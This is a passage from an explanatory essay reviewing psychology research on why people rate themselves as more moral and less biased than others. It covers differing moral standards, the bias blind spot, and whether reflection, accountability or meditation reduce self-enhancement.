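For example, Ruth's total by her own code is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 76. Each of the three comes first by their own code, even if they all agree on every score.

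If everyone uses the same weights, only one of them can come first, unless there is a tie. With equal weights, Omar comes first. If honesty counts for half and the other two virtues for a quarter each, Ruth comes first with 72.5. Lena comes first only if loyalty counts for more than half, assuming the other two virtues share the rest equally.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2017 that people could all rank themselves first by their own standards without flattering themselves. Suppose several people value the same trait but have different evidence about what matters most to it. Each works on what they have reason to think matters most, and improves. If they learn nothing that should change their minds, each can reasonably conclude that they now have the most of the trait. Schwitzgebel's example is historians of philosophy, who may reasonably disagree about whether it matters most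 to know the original language, the historical context or the work of other scholars. He thought the argument might apply especially well to ethics, where a conservative Christian and a liberal atheist may each live by a reasonable code and reasonably think themselves the better person. He also admitted that he found the view very comforting to his self-image.

The argument depends on people living by their codes, but Bollich's recordings and the studies of charitable giving suggest that people are poor judges of whether they do. Omar might sincerely value generosity, believe he lives by it, and give little.

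Different weights also cannot explain why Tappin and McKay's participants rated themselves as so much more honest than the average person, because the weight they gave to honesty should not affect how honest they rated themselves or anyone else. Participants may have defined honesty differently. For example, a blunt person might take it to mean speaking frankly, while a tactful person might take it to mean never cheating. But their definitions would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole gap.

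### The economists' version

Santos-Pinto and Sobel turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. In it, people start with some time or talent, use it to become as good as they can by their own standard, and then judge everyone by that standard.

Suppose two drivers each have 100 hours to practise parking and driving on ice. The city driver thinks parking matters twice as much, so she measures ability as

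2 × √(hours of parking) + √(hours on ice).

Because of the square roots, each extra hour helps less than the one before. Her best plan is to spend 80 hours on parking and 20 on ice, which gives her a score of 22.4. The other driver lives in the north and thinks ice matters twice as much as parking, so he spends 20 hours on parking and 80 on ice. By her standard he scores only 17.9, but by his own he scores 22.4 and she scores 17.9. He would have needed about 156 hours of practice, divided the same way, for her to consider him her equal.

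Nobody who started with the same resources as you can look better than you by your own standard, because you could have done what they did but chose something you thought was better. So everyone will rank themselves first if people differ only in their standards. If they also differ in time or talent, some will rank themselves low, as the city driver would if she compared herself with people who had practised for 300 hours.

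Differing standards can explain higher self-ratings than uncertainty can. Uncertainty could not easily explain why so many of Svenson's American drivers put themselves in the top 30 percent, but if each driver uses a different standard, all of them can be in the top 30 percent by their own standards.

The model also suggests why broad traits leave more room for favourable self-ratings than narrow ones. Suppose everyone cares about two virtues, picked at random. If there are three to choose from, the chance that a stranger cares about the same two as you is 1 in 3. If there are six, it is 1 in 15. So the more virtues a trait covers, the more likely other people are to seem to have worked on the wrong ones.

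Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, applies similar reasoning to actions. People who choose the action they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated. Suppose there are three ways to help a friend out of debt, and each works half the time. Each person estimates the chances at 60, 50 and 40 percent, but which option gets which estimate varies at random from person to person. Everyone chooses the option they rated at 60 percent. They rate other people's choices at 50 percent on average, so they expect to do better than others, though everyone succeeds equally often. Van den Steen shows that the same process leads people to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes.

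Ruth, Omar and Lena disagree about what matters, and they could all be right about the ordinary facts. The people trying to help their friends are all too optimistic, and their disagreement is about what works. Many moral disagreements are partly about what works. Two people who care equally about the poor may disagree about whether to give money to beggars or to charities, and each may feel more generous than the other. Evidence about what happens to the money could show that one of them is wrong.

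### Living by a standard or choosing one that flatters

The same pattern could arise in reverse if people notice what they are good at and decide that this is what matters. Ruth may have become honest because she valued honesty, but she may instead value it because she has never been much tempted to lie. Santos-Pinto and Sobel acknowledge that most of their results would also hold if people fitted their standards to their skills.

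Dunning, Perie and Story found in 1991 that people tend to value the qualities they think they have. Participants chose which attributes, such as a good vocabulary or logical reasoning, were the best examples of intelligence. A week later, they tended to rate themselves highly on the attributes they had chosen. The correlation does not show whether the value or the skill came first.

Santos-Pinto and Sobel suggest looking at qualities that people cannot change. Basketball players can practise free throws but cannot make themselves taller. If tall players think height matters more to the game than short players do, they have probably adjusted the standard to suit themselves. Researchers might test morality similarly by checking whether people who were placid from early childhood consider patience a greater virtue than quick-tempered people do. Santos-Pinto and Sobel knew of no study that had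 compared self-ratings on changeable and unchangeable qualities in this way.

They also mention a study of drivers as possible support for their account. Drivers with a month's experience rated themselves below average, those with a year's experience rated themselves above average, and those with three years' experience rated themselves higher still. We would expect this if people gradually improve by their own standards. But new drivers are worse than most, so their low ratings may simply have been accurate.

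There is more direct evidence that people adjust their standards to flatter themselves. In the research for *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, psychologists led participants to describe themselves more favourably, which the participants tended to do by changing their definition of the trait. They had only just adopted these definitions, so they could not have spent years living by them. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) argue that self-serving definitions of success are crucial to inflated self-ratings in general.

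The 1989 experiment with lists of attributes does not settle how often people's standards differ sincerely and how often they differ because people choose flattering ones, since a fixed list limits both. Both probably occur, often in the same person. A standard is more likely to be sincere if someone held it before they knew how well they would meet it, and if they keep it after it has counted against them. For example, someone who switched from valuing loyalty to valuing self-reliance when a friend needed a loan has reason to be suspicious of the change.

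### From "best by my code" to "best"

Even if Ruth sincerely holds her code, she has to assume that it is correct, or at least better than the other two, to get from "I am the best of us by my code" to "I am the best of us".

Coming first by her own code is no evidence that the code is right, because she has shaped her life around it and would come first either way. Suppose she thinks that one of the three codes must be right and gives hers a one in three chance. Coming first by it shouldn't change that chance, so her chance of being the best of the three is also one in three.

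Suppose she thinks her own code has a 40 percent chance of being right and the other two have 30 percent each. Her expected score is then 0.4 × 76 + 0.3 × 64 + 0.3 × 60 = 67.6, and Omar's, by the same method, is 67.8. Although she considers her code the most likely to be right, she should expect Omar to score slightly higher because he does reasonably well by all three. This assumes that a point is worth the same under each code, which philosophers dispute.

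Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the three friends disagree about a fact, as they might about the height of a hill, so at most one of them has the right weights. Everyone can still be reasonable, which is all Schwitzgebel claimed. There may also be no exact weights, in which case it may be false that any of the three is better than the others.

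Following a badly mistaken code faithfully can make someone worse. A man who puts family honour above everything may beat up his sister's boyfriend and still rank first by his own code. A realist can still defend one code against another, and there are good arguments against this man's. But to defend her code, Ruth has to show why honesty matters so much, and how honest she is is irrelevant to that. People easily overlook the need for such a defence because of naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are, which makes a personal code feel like a plain description of right and wrong.

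Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a code. If each person has their own code, Ruth, Omar and Lena can all be right when they say "I am the most moral of us". But Ruth's claim then means only that she fits her own code better than Omar and Lena do, and Omar can agree with that without thinking any less of himself. Ruth cannot defend her claim as true by her own code and then treat it as a reason for Omar to look up to her, let alone to live by her rules.

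Many relativists tie moral truth to a society's code, not to each individual's. On this view, people in the same society share a standard, so no more than half of them can be above the median. Similarly, in Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model, people who compare themselves only with others who share their standard do not overrate themselves as a group.

Judging people by how faithfully they follow their own conscience, whatever it tells them, still applies a shared standard. If Ruth, Omar and Lena are equally faithful to their codes, they are equally good by that standard. Tappin and McKay make a related point about a typical person they call Jane, who uses the vagueness of "moral" to think very well of herself. If the word is vague enough for Jane to be excellent in her own way, most other people may be just as moral in theirs. Jane could accept this and still be proud of how she lives, but she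 would have to stop believing that she is better than they are.

### Whether people apply their own code to themselves

Ranking first by one's own moral code also means little unless one applies the code as strictly to oneself as to others. In *Being good to look good*, Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who claim a strong moral character are this consistent. They suspected that some people make the claim partly to look good. Condemning others is a fairly easy way to look good, whereas meeting the same standard oneself can take time or money.

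In their most direct test, 201 Americans chose between splitting $10 equally with a stranger and keeping $8 of it, with a 5 percent chance that the payment would be real. They then rated how acceptable their choice was. Another 100 people rated the same choices made by someone else. Observers who said that being moral was central to their identity judged the selfish choice more harshly. There was no such relationship among the 69 people who had made the selfish choice themselves. The difference between the two groups was clear only among people who cared a lot about their status.

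Part of this apparent double standard could come from how the groups formed. Only people who kept the $8 rated their own selfish choice, and anyone who thought it unacceptable had probably split the money instead. The strict people who remained may have been those who sincerely saw nothing wrong with keeping more, and they might have excused a stranger too. This does not explain why concern for status made a difference. People with a stronger moral identity were also more likely to split the money equally, so their good opinion of themselves had some basis.

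A second experiment avoided this problem by assigning 198 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, to imagine either themselves or a co-worker behaving badly at work, for example by telling a friend about a confidential project. Among people who worried little about how they came across, those who said they were more sensitive to injustice blamed themselves more. Among people who worried a lot about it, those who were more sensitive to injustice blamed the co-worker more, but not themselves. Dong and colleagues describe this second group as more lenient towards themselves, but the result behind that description was close to zero and could easily have been chance. There is better evidence that they were harsher on others.

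Dong and colleagues also analysed a European survey of 34,323 people in 25 countries. People who cared more about kindness and fairness condemned acts such as exaggerating an insurance claim more strongly, especially if they valued status and success. They also reported committing fewer such acts. The interviewers didn't ask people to judge their own acts, so the survey can't show a double standard, and some people may have hidden their offences.

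Together, these studies give reason to doubt a strong claim to moral character mainly when it comes from someone who cares a lot about reputation. Even slight leniency toward oneself can change a ranking. By Lena's code, she scores 69 points and Omar scores 65. If she rated her own loyalty ten points higher than she would rate the same loyalty in someone else, her total should be 63, which puts Omar ahead even by her code.

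## Why do people see bias in others and not in themselves?

If Lena rated her own loyalty ten points too high, she probably wouldn't notice, though Omar might. People could correct for their own bias if they saw it, but the bias blind spot makes this harder, because people who think they are less biased than others have little reason to lower their high opinion of themselves.

Pronin, Lin and Ross first measured the blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford University students short descriptions of eight biases, calling each a "tendency" or "effect" to avoid the word "bias". One was the self-serving bias, which leads people to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency, from 1 to 9. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75,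 and rated themselves lower on all eight.

Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so in a second survey, 30 students from the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. But some of this gap must be an error, because the students were rating one another. If they had all judged accurately, the two averages would have been about the same.

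The second survey also covered three weaknesses that people can easily notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy. The planning fallacy is a bias toward expecting to finish tasks sooner than one does, but people find out about it when they miss a deadline. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these three weaknesses, though the difference could have been chance. Pronin and colleagues concluded that people mainly deny the biases they can't observe in themselves.

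*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. On average, people rated themselves as less biased than others, with an effect size of −1.00. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 84 people in 100 rated themselves this way. For the three ordinary weaknesses, the effect size was −0.34, which on the same assumption means that about 63 people in 100 rated themselves lower than others.

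| Participants | Own biases | Others' biases | Own weaknesses | Others' weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Stanford students (Pronin and colleagues) | 5.05 | 5.85 | 5.68 | 5.05 |
| 45 Hong Kong students (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 5.60 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| 303 Americans (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 4.64 | 5.78 | 5.35 | 5.87 |
| 621 Americans (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 4.69 | 6.48 | 5.52 | 6.25 |

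People seem to think they have fewer ordinary weaknesses than others, and the original survey was probably too small to detect this. But in every sample, the gap between how people rated themselves and how they rated others was larger for biases than for ordinary weaknesses, as the original explanation predicts.

According to the review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023), the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures and affects people making important decisions in investing, medicine and law. Doctors, for example, tend to think that gifts from drug companies influence their colleagues but not themselves.

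### A test with winners and losers

In surveys, people judge biases in general. In their third study, Pronin and colleagues instead looked at how people judge a bias that they and someone else have just shown. Twenty pairs of students who had not met before took what they thought was a test of social intelligence, in which they matched 18 photographs to 18 self-descriptions. The researchers ignored the answers and randomly told one member of each pair that they had scored 14 and ranked at the 80th percentile, and the other that they had scored 6 and ranked at the 30th. Both then rated how valid the test was.

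In 15 of the 20 pairs, the "winner" thought the test was more valid than the "loser" did. In these pairs, winners rated its validity at 4.53 out of 7 on average and losers at 2.13. The researchers then described the self-serving tendency to everyone, showed them both partners' scores and opinions of the test, and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. On average, participants rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

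Most of this difference came from the winners, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The losers gave their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40. The winners had some reason to rate their partners higher, because the losers' ratings were further from the middle of the scale than the winners' own. When the researchers asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead of influence, the overall difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

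The study also had no pairs in which both people got the same result. Every loser whom a winner judged biased also disagreed with the winner about the test, so the study can't separate the effect of judging another person from the effect of disagreement. The study was small, and Chandrashekar and colleagues did not repeat it.

### One decision from inside and outside

Suppose Helen, a manager, hires Tom, who went to the same university as she did. Her colleague Paul suspects favouritism. Helen takes this seriously and thinks back over her decision. She remembers comparing the applications and being impressed by Tom's answers, and she can't remember giving any weight to his university, so she concludes that it made no difference. Paul can't see her thoughts, but he knows that three of the last four people she hired went to her university, so he concludes that it did make a difference.

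Helen is judging herself by introspection, which means looking into her own thoughts and motives, while Paul is judging her by her behaviour. Introspection can miss favouritism because it may not feel like favouritism. A liking for people with a familiar background would probably make Tom's answers seem more impressive to Helen, and she would later remember only that they were impressive.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people sometimes ask themselves whether a bias has affected their judgement. They usually find no trace of one and come away reassured, because they trust introspection to reveal influences that work outside awareness, a mistake called the introspection illusion. They trust other people's introspection less. If Helen explains her reasons, Paul will probably give them less weight than he would give his own in a similar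 case.

Paul's evidence is more useful than Helen's, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose that one in five applicants went to Helen's university and that all the applicants were equally good. The chance that an impartial manager would choose at least three of them in four hires is

4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.027,

or about 3 percent. If three in five applicants went there, the chance is 48 percent, and Paul has little reason to be suspicious.

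Paul also thinks the other candidate was better, which makes him more suspicious. Because of naive realism, people expect anyone reasonable with the same information to see things as they do. They think the facts support their own view, so when someone disagrees, they look for a cause in that person, such as carelessness or bias. Paul may have preferred the other candidate because she reminded him of himself, but if he wondered about this, he would probably find no trace of it either.

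Knowing about biases may make this worse by giving people more ways to explain others' mistakes. *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) reports three large studies in which people attributed more bias to others than to themselves. In two of them, the difference was especially large among people who strongly believed that such biases exist.

### How much is self-esteem?

Self-esteem also contributes. Helen would prefer not to find that she is biased, so she may stop looking once she has a reassuring answer. Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about 16 biases to try to separate this motive from the difficulty of noticing a bias. Six psychology students rated how bad each bias makes a person look and how aware people eventually become of showing it.

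The travellers rated themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that people seldom notice, by 0.53 points on a nine-point scale, and to biases that look bad, by 0.61 points. They saw almost no difference between themselves and others on biases that are easier to notice or to excuse. But the biases that people seldom notice were mostly the same ones that look bad, so the survey could not show whether being hard to notice or looking bad mattered more.

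Pronin and colleagues suggest that this overlap arises because people who notice a fault in themselves and can't get rid of it tend to decide that it is common and forgivable. When they notice a fault they find shameful, they try hard to get rid of it, so the shameful faults they still have are mostly ones they haven't noticed. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures the size of a person's blind spot. People rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, and their score is the average difference between the two ratings. Of 661 Americans who took it, 85 percent showed a blind spot. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two sittings eight days apart.

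The blind spot doesn't seem to be simply vanity, since its size was only weakly related to how highly people thought of themselves. The correlation was 0.15 with self-esteem, 0.04 with narcissism and −0.02 with a scale of feelings of superiority. In another sample, people with larger blind spots rated themselves slightly higher than people with smaller ones did on easy tasks such as using a mouse, but slightly lower on hard tasks such as juggling. Vanity would have raised both ratings. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that people with larger blind spots rely heavily on their first impression of themselves and don't correct it by thinking about others. Self-enhancement may still play some part, because these people were also more likely to say they recognised the items on a list that included invented ones.

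People who think others are more biased than they are might also be expected to ignore advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weight of 30 household objects. After each estimate, participants saw another person's guess and could change their own. The researchers measured how much they used the advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 10 kilograms, sees another person's guess of 20 and settles on 13 has moved 30% of the way towards the advice. People with larger blind spots moved less.

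### Testing the introspection account

In 2007, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked people how they had judged their own biases or someone else's. Those who judged themselves said they had relied more on examining their own thoughts and motives, while those who judged others said they had relied more on how people generally behave.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) asked 404 people similar questions and found a weaker pattern. On a seven-point scale, people rated their use of introspection at 4.38 when judging themselves and 4.35 when judging others. They rated their use of general behaviour higher in both cases, at 4.67 and 4.80. People who showed more of the predicted pattern had slightly larger blind spots, but the correlation (0.11) was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for ability and open-mindedness.

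This counts somewhat against the introspection account, but the test relies on people's reports of how they reached a judgement. If the account is right, people are poor at observing how they do this. Helen might sincerely say that she had considered how managers generally behave, even if she had based her judgement on her clear memory of Tom's answers. A better test would change what people attend to and see whether their judgements change.

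### Does intelligence protect people?

West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that intelligent people were no better than others at seeing their own biases. Their measures included students' self-reported SAT scores, the Cognitive Reflection Test and a scale of open-minded thinking. People who scored higher on any of these had slightly larger blind spots.

Scopelliti and colleagues did not find this pattern. Blind spot size correlated at −0.13 with people's reported SAT math scores and at 0.10 with their verbal scores, which could have been chance. Among 101 people who took a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the correlation was −0.23, so those who reasoned more carefully had somewhat smaller blind spots. People with more education also had smaller blind spots.

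The researchers asked about different biases, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement. West and colleagues used errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, while Scopelliti and colleagues used mostly social biases, such as favouring one's own group. Mandel and colleagues gave the 14 descriptions from Scopelliti and colleagues to 653 people, who also took a short intelligence test, and found a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and the blind spot. They found the same correlation in their sample of 404 people, who rated a mixture of both types of bias.

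The correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and the bias blind spot is small. On average, the 653 people rated others about half a point more biased than themselves on a seven-point scale. We would expect that gap to be about 0.2 points wider for someone one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence. The correlation also arose differently in the two samples. In the first, more intelligent people rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated others as more biased. It is therefore unclear how intelligence affects the blind spot, though it doesn't reliably protect people from it.

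Popular accounts have turned this into the claim that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the magazine article "Why smart people are stupid" for this mistake. The post notes that West and colleagues themselves wrote that most biases are weaker in people with more cognitive ability. Mandel and colleagues also tested their participants for six biases. More intelligent participants were less prone to three of them, and intelligence made no clear difference to the other three. So intelligent people are somewhat less prone to certain biases, but they are no more willing to admit that they are as prone as other people to the rest.

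### Do people who claim less bias have less?

Some people who claim to be less biased than average must be right. If such claims were generally accurate, people with large "blind spots", who rate themselves as much less biased than others, would in fact be less biased.

Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six sets of decision problems. One set measured whether they could ignore money they had already spent, and another measured whether they knew the limits of their own knowledge. People with large blind spots were not noticeably better or worse at making decisions than other people. The size of the blind spot had an average correlation of only 0.08 with performance, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant.

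Mandel and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing people on the same six biases they had rated themselves on. One of these was outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. To measure it, researchers can describe the same decision to two groups, with a good ending for one and a bad ending for the other. The more the groups' opinions differ, the stronger the bias. If people who claimed to be less prone to outcome bias were right, their opinions should have differed less between the two endings.

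It was not, and the same was true of four of the other five biases. The exception was the halo effect, the tendency to let one of a person's good qualities, such as good looks, improve one's opinion of their other qualities. People who claimed a greater advantage over others on this bias did show less of it. But six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one statistically significant result by luck.

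These tests could easily have missed a modest relationship, because each person saw only one version of each problem and the researchers could not measure any individual's bias precisely. Still, the available evidence gives no good reason to believe someone who claims to be less biased than others, even if that person is intelligent.

### Does the question create the effect?

In these surveys, researchers tell participants that people show a certain tendency, then ask how much the average person shows it and how much they show it themselves. Participants who trust the researchers can't easily answer "not at all" for the average person, because that would contradict what they were just told. But they haven't been told whether they show the tendency themselves, so they are freer to rate themselves low. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this ordinary way of interpreting what people say may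 produce much of the blind spot.

Mandel and colleagues predicted that if participants were partly repeating what the researchers had told them, most would rate others above the middle of the scale, and their ratings of others would vary less than their ratings of themselves. Both predictions were correct. In the sample of 653 people, 74 percent rated others above the middle on average, and 50 percent rated themselves above it. In the sample of 404, the figures were 78 and 62 percent. Mandel and colleagues conclude that this explanation has more support than the other two they tested, introspection and a real difference in bias.

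However, an ordinary blind spot would produce the same results. If people sincerely believe that others are more biased, more of them will rate others above the middle. Self-ratings should also vary more in any case, because each participant rates a different person when rating themselves, whereas they all rate the same average respondent when rating others.

The wording of the 14 descriptions allows a rough check of whether participants were repeating what they had read. If they were, they should have given the average American higher ratings after the seven descriptions of people in general than after the seven about what "some people" do. But the first 172 people who answered the questionnaire from Scopelliti and colleagues gave average ratings of 5.45 after the statements about "some people" and 5.34 after the general ones. The gap between self and others was about 1.4 points for both.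 In the data from Mandel and colleagues, the ratings of others were 4.78 and 4.70, respectively. The biases differ in other ways too, so a proper test would have to describe the same bias to different people in different words.

How much more bias people see in others than in themselves seems to depend on who the others are. Scopelliti and colleagues asked about the average American and found a gap of 1.48 points on a seven-point scale. Mandel and colleagues used the same descriptions and scale but asked about the average survey respondent, and found a gap of 0.53. The samples also differed, but part of the apparent blind spot may be a low opinion of the average American.

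People don't always see more bias in a particular person than in themselves. In Pronin and colleagues' first survey, students generally rated one of their parents as no more biased than themselves. Mandel and colleagues think this supports their explanation, since a statement about people in general reveals little about someone's mother. But the winners in the test-score study still saw more bias in a particular person than in themselves. Feelings about the other person may explain the difference. *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased*, a 2026 paper, examines how people attribute bias to familiar others who arouse strong feelings. If dislike makes people see more bias, affection may explain why the students saw no more bias in their parents than in themselves.

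## Does self-reflection correct the error?

Someone who learns that most people overrate themselves can recheck their own ratings, but whether this helps depends on how they do it. The evidence is better for writing down times they lied than for searching their mind for a feeling of bias.

### Reading about the bias

Pronin and colleagues tested a simple form of reflection with 91 Stanford students. The students compared themselves with other Stanford students on dependability, objectivity, consideration for others, snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness. Across the six traits, 79 of them (87 percent) rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and predicted how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them.

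Of these 79 students, 24 percent said the measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Another 63 percent said their ratings were accurate, and 13 percent said they had been too modest.

If "average" means the median, only about 46 of the 91 students could be above it, so at least 33 of the 79 who rated themselves above average were wrong. But only 19 said they had overrated themselves. Any one student who stood by a high rating may have been right, and each of them probably thought so.

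The study had no comparison group that skipped the description, so it can't show how much difference the description made. Perhaps even fewer students would have admitted to overrating themselves without it. Mandel and colleagues note that other researchers have replicated effects from the same paper, but those effects came from its surveys about biases in general, not from this study.

People may also resist the description because it is unflattering. *Motivated bias blind spot* reports that people saw less difference between themselves and others when the description of a bias stressed its good outcomes instead of its bad ones.

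### Searching for signs of bias

People who examine their own thoughts for bias rarely find any. In a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (edited by Zanna, 2009), Emily Pronin describes an experiment in which she and Matthew Kugler recorded people's thoughts while they compared themselves with the average person. Only 1 of the 32 people showed any awareness of possible bias. Those who placed themselves further above average did not rate themselves as noticeably more biased (a correlation of 0.09). Observers who saw the self-comparisons did rate them as more biased (0.34), and hearing the recorded thoughts did not change the observers' judgments.

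People sometimes admit bias when they notice a feeling they take as a sign of it. In another experiment in Pronin's chapter, students at a selective American university read about a plan to lower the scores of applicants from the north-eastern states by 20 percent. Students from those states were annoyed, and took their annoyance as a sign that they were biased. The researchers had printed the plan on purple paper and told some students that the colour irritated people. North-eastern students who heard this false explanation dismissed a real clue to their bias, and rated themselves as less biased than the other north-eastern students did.

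Even people who know that their method is biased may trust the result. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) told participants that they had failed a test, then had some of them judge its quality by focusing on its weaknesses. In two more experiments, people rated paintings using either a biased or an objective method. Those who used a biased method called it relatively biased and gave biased judgements, but then said they had been relatively objective. In the last experiment, participants also predicted how biased the method would make them, and after using it they thought they had been more objective than they had predicted.

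One explanation is that people remember trying to be fair. Pronin's chapter describes a related study in which some students predicted how likely they were to get a good job or develop lung cancer, while others only imagined making such predictions. The students who had made predictions were less willing to admit that they might be biased. If this explanation is right, thinking hard about whether they are wise may leave people with a stronger memory of having been careful, whether or not their answer is more accurate.

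### Learning why the search fails

Pronin and Kugler also tried teaching people about the limits of introspection. Some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, which described experiments in which influences outside awareness had changed people's behaviour, and explained that people rely too much on introspection because they don't notice such influences. A control group read an unrelated scientific article. All the students then compared their own biases with those of their classmates, in what they thought was a separate study.

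The control group showed the usual bias blind spot, but students who had read an article about introspection showed none. Pronin suggests that warnings about a bias often fail because people understand the bias but still expect to notice it in themselves. The article gave the students a reason not to be reassured when they looked for bias in themselves and found none.

This result is promising, but it concerns what students said about their biases shortly after a lesson, and they may have gone on making the same biased judgements. Saying "I am as biased as my classmates" is an improvement for a group that would otherwise claim to be less biased, but it doesn't tell any student which opinions to change. Mandel and colleagues found weaker support for the introspection account, but they used a different kind of test, in which people reported how they had judged themselves, so their finding doesn't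 settle whether this lesson would work again.

### Asking what one is like, and why

Reflection can help people remember what they already believe about themselves. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, asked 45 women to rate their own intelligence, looks, athletic ability, social skills and artistic talent. A friend of each woman rated her on the same qualities. Some of the women had to remember an eight-digit number while they answered, which left them less able to reflect. The others had the number on paper. The average correlation between a woman's ratings and her friend's was 0.43 for those who had to remember the number and 0.71 for those who didn't.

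This is some of the best evidence in favour of reflection, but it shows agreement only about a person's relative strengths. The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each pair of friends across the five qualities. A high correlation means that a woman and her friend agreed about, for example, whether she was more artistic than athletic. They could agree perfectly about this while both rating her far too high.

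Reflection made the women more modest about their social skills and artistic talent, but made no clear difference to how they rated their intelligence. On a ten-point scale, women who had to remember the number rated their social skills an average of 0.32 points higher than their friends did, while women who could reflect rated theirs 0.83 points lower than their friends did. The pattern for artistic talent was similar.

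Hixon and Swann compared 46 women with either very high or very low opinions of their social abilities. Each saw one flattering and one less flattering evaluation of herself, both supposedly written by trainee psychologists, and had either 10 or 45 seconds to read them. With only 10 seconds, both groups thought the flattering evaluation was more accurate. With 45 seconds, women with low opinions of themselves no longer clearly favoured it, but women with high opinions favoured it as much as before. Reflection seems to have returned the women to their usual views of themselves, and most people's usual view is already favourable.

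Asking people *why* they have a trait does more to weaken a flattering self-view. Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007), in *The Why's the Limit*, asked students to write down reasons why they might or might not have good traits (honest, kind, trustworthy) or bad ones (dishonest, unkind, untrustworthy). A control group listed uses for a spoon, a brick and a briefcase. All 88 students then rated how well the traits described them on a scale from 1 to 15. Students who had written reasons rated themselves lower than the control group on the good traits (an average of 12.20 against 13.09) and higher on the bad ones (3.68 against 3.03), although the difference for the bad traits could more easily have been chance.

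A second experiment, with 180 students, tested which parts of the exercise mattered. Only students who wrote down reasons about themselves became more modest. Thinking of reasons without writing them down had no clear effect, and neither did students' writing about how much of each trait they had or about an acquaintance's traits. Everyone had three minutes per trait, so the difference did not come from spending longer on the task. However, each condition had only about ten students.

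This may have worked because the reasons were almost all memories of particular acts or habits, such as lying to parents about a night out. People can judge their own honesty from a general impression, but to give reasons on both sides they need examples, some of which will be embarrassing. Even so, students in the first experiment labelled 73 percent of their reasons about good traits as confirming that they had them.

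The change was small and may not last. In a third experiment, 51 students rated themselves before and after the exercise. Those who had written reasons became less sure of their original ratings (12.03 out of 15, compared with 13.49 in the control group) and then lowered them. They were nearly as sure of their new ratings as the other students were of theirs. None of the three experiments compared the ratings with anyone's conduct, so they can't establish whether the lower ratings were more accurate. An unusually honest student, for example, may have had no reason to lower her rating.

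### Having to defend the rating

People also become more modest when they expect to explain themselves to someone else. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002), students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars or Saturn, then graded it themselves for qualities such as clarity and logic. Before grading, some were told they would have to justify their grades to a reader, and others that their grades would be anonymous.

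| Students | Top of the scale | Average grade if anonymous | Average grade if the student had to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 9 | 6.82 | 6.31 |
| 82 | 11 | 9.43 | 7.71 |
| 150 | 11 | 8.27 | 7.21 |
| 115 | 11 | 7.79 | 7.09 |

The largest drop, in the second row, was roughly from a B+ to a B. It was about the same size whether the reader was a prize-winning graduate student or a pupil at the local high school.

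The third row leaves out a group of students who had to justify their grades in writing without giving their names. They averaged 7.94, which was not clearly lower than the grades of students who had nothing to justify. In the last experiment, students who had to justify their grades to a harsh judge averaged 6.37, while those who expected a relaxed and uncritical reader averaged 7.78. Students seem to have given lower grades mainly because they expected somebody to judge them personally.

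Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't show whether the students thought less of their essays or only wanted to avoid looking conceited. The result for anonymous students suggests that appearances mattered. But students who expected a harsh judge also reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers, and a follow-up experiment, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, found that the lower grades they gave themselves came from this attention to weaknesses. Nobody else graded the essays, so we don't know whether the lower grades were fairer.

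The same research group ran all these experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by other researchers would be. In a later review, Sedikides judged the success of such methods "mixed, difficult to implement, and probably short-lived".

### Meditation and yoga

Many people take up meditation or yoga partly to become less preoccupied with themselves. *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (Gebauer et al., 2018) tested whether this happens by following 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks. In both experiments, self-enhancement was higher with the practice than without it.

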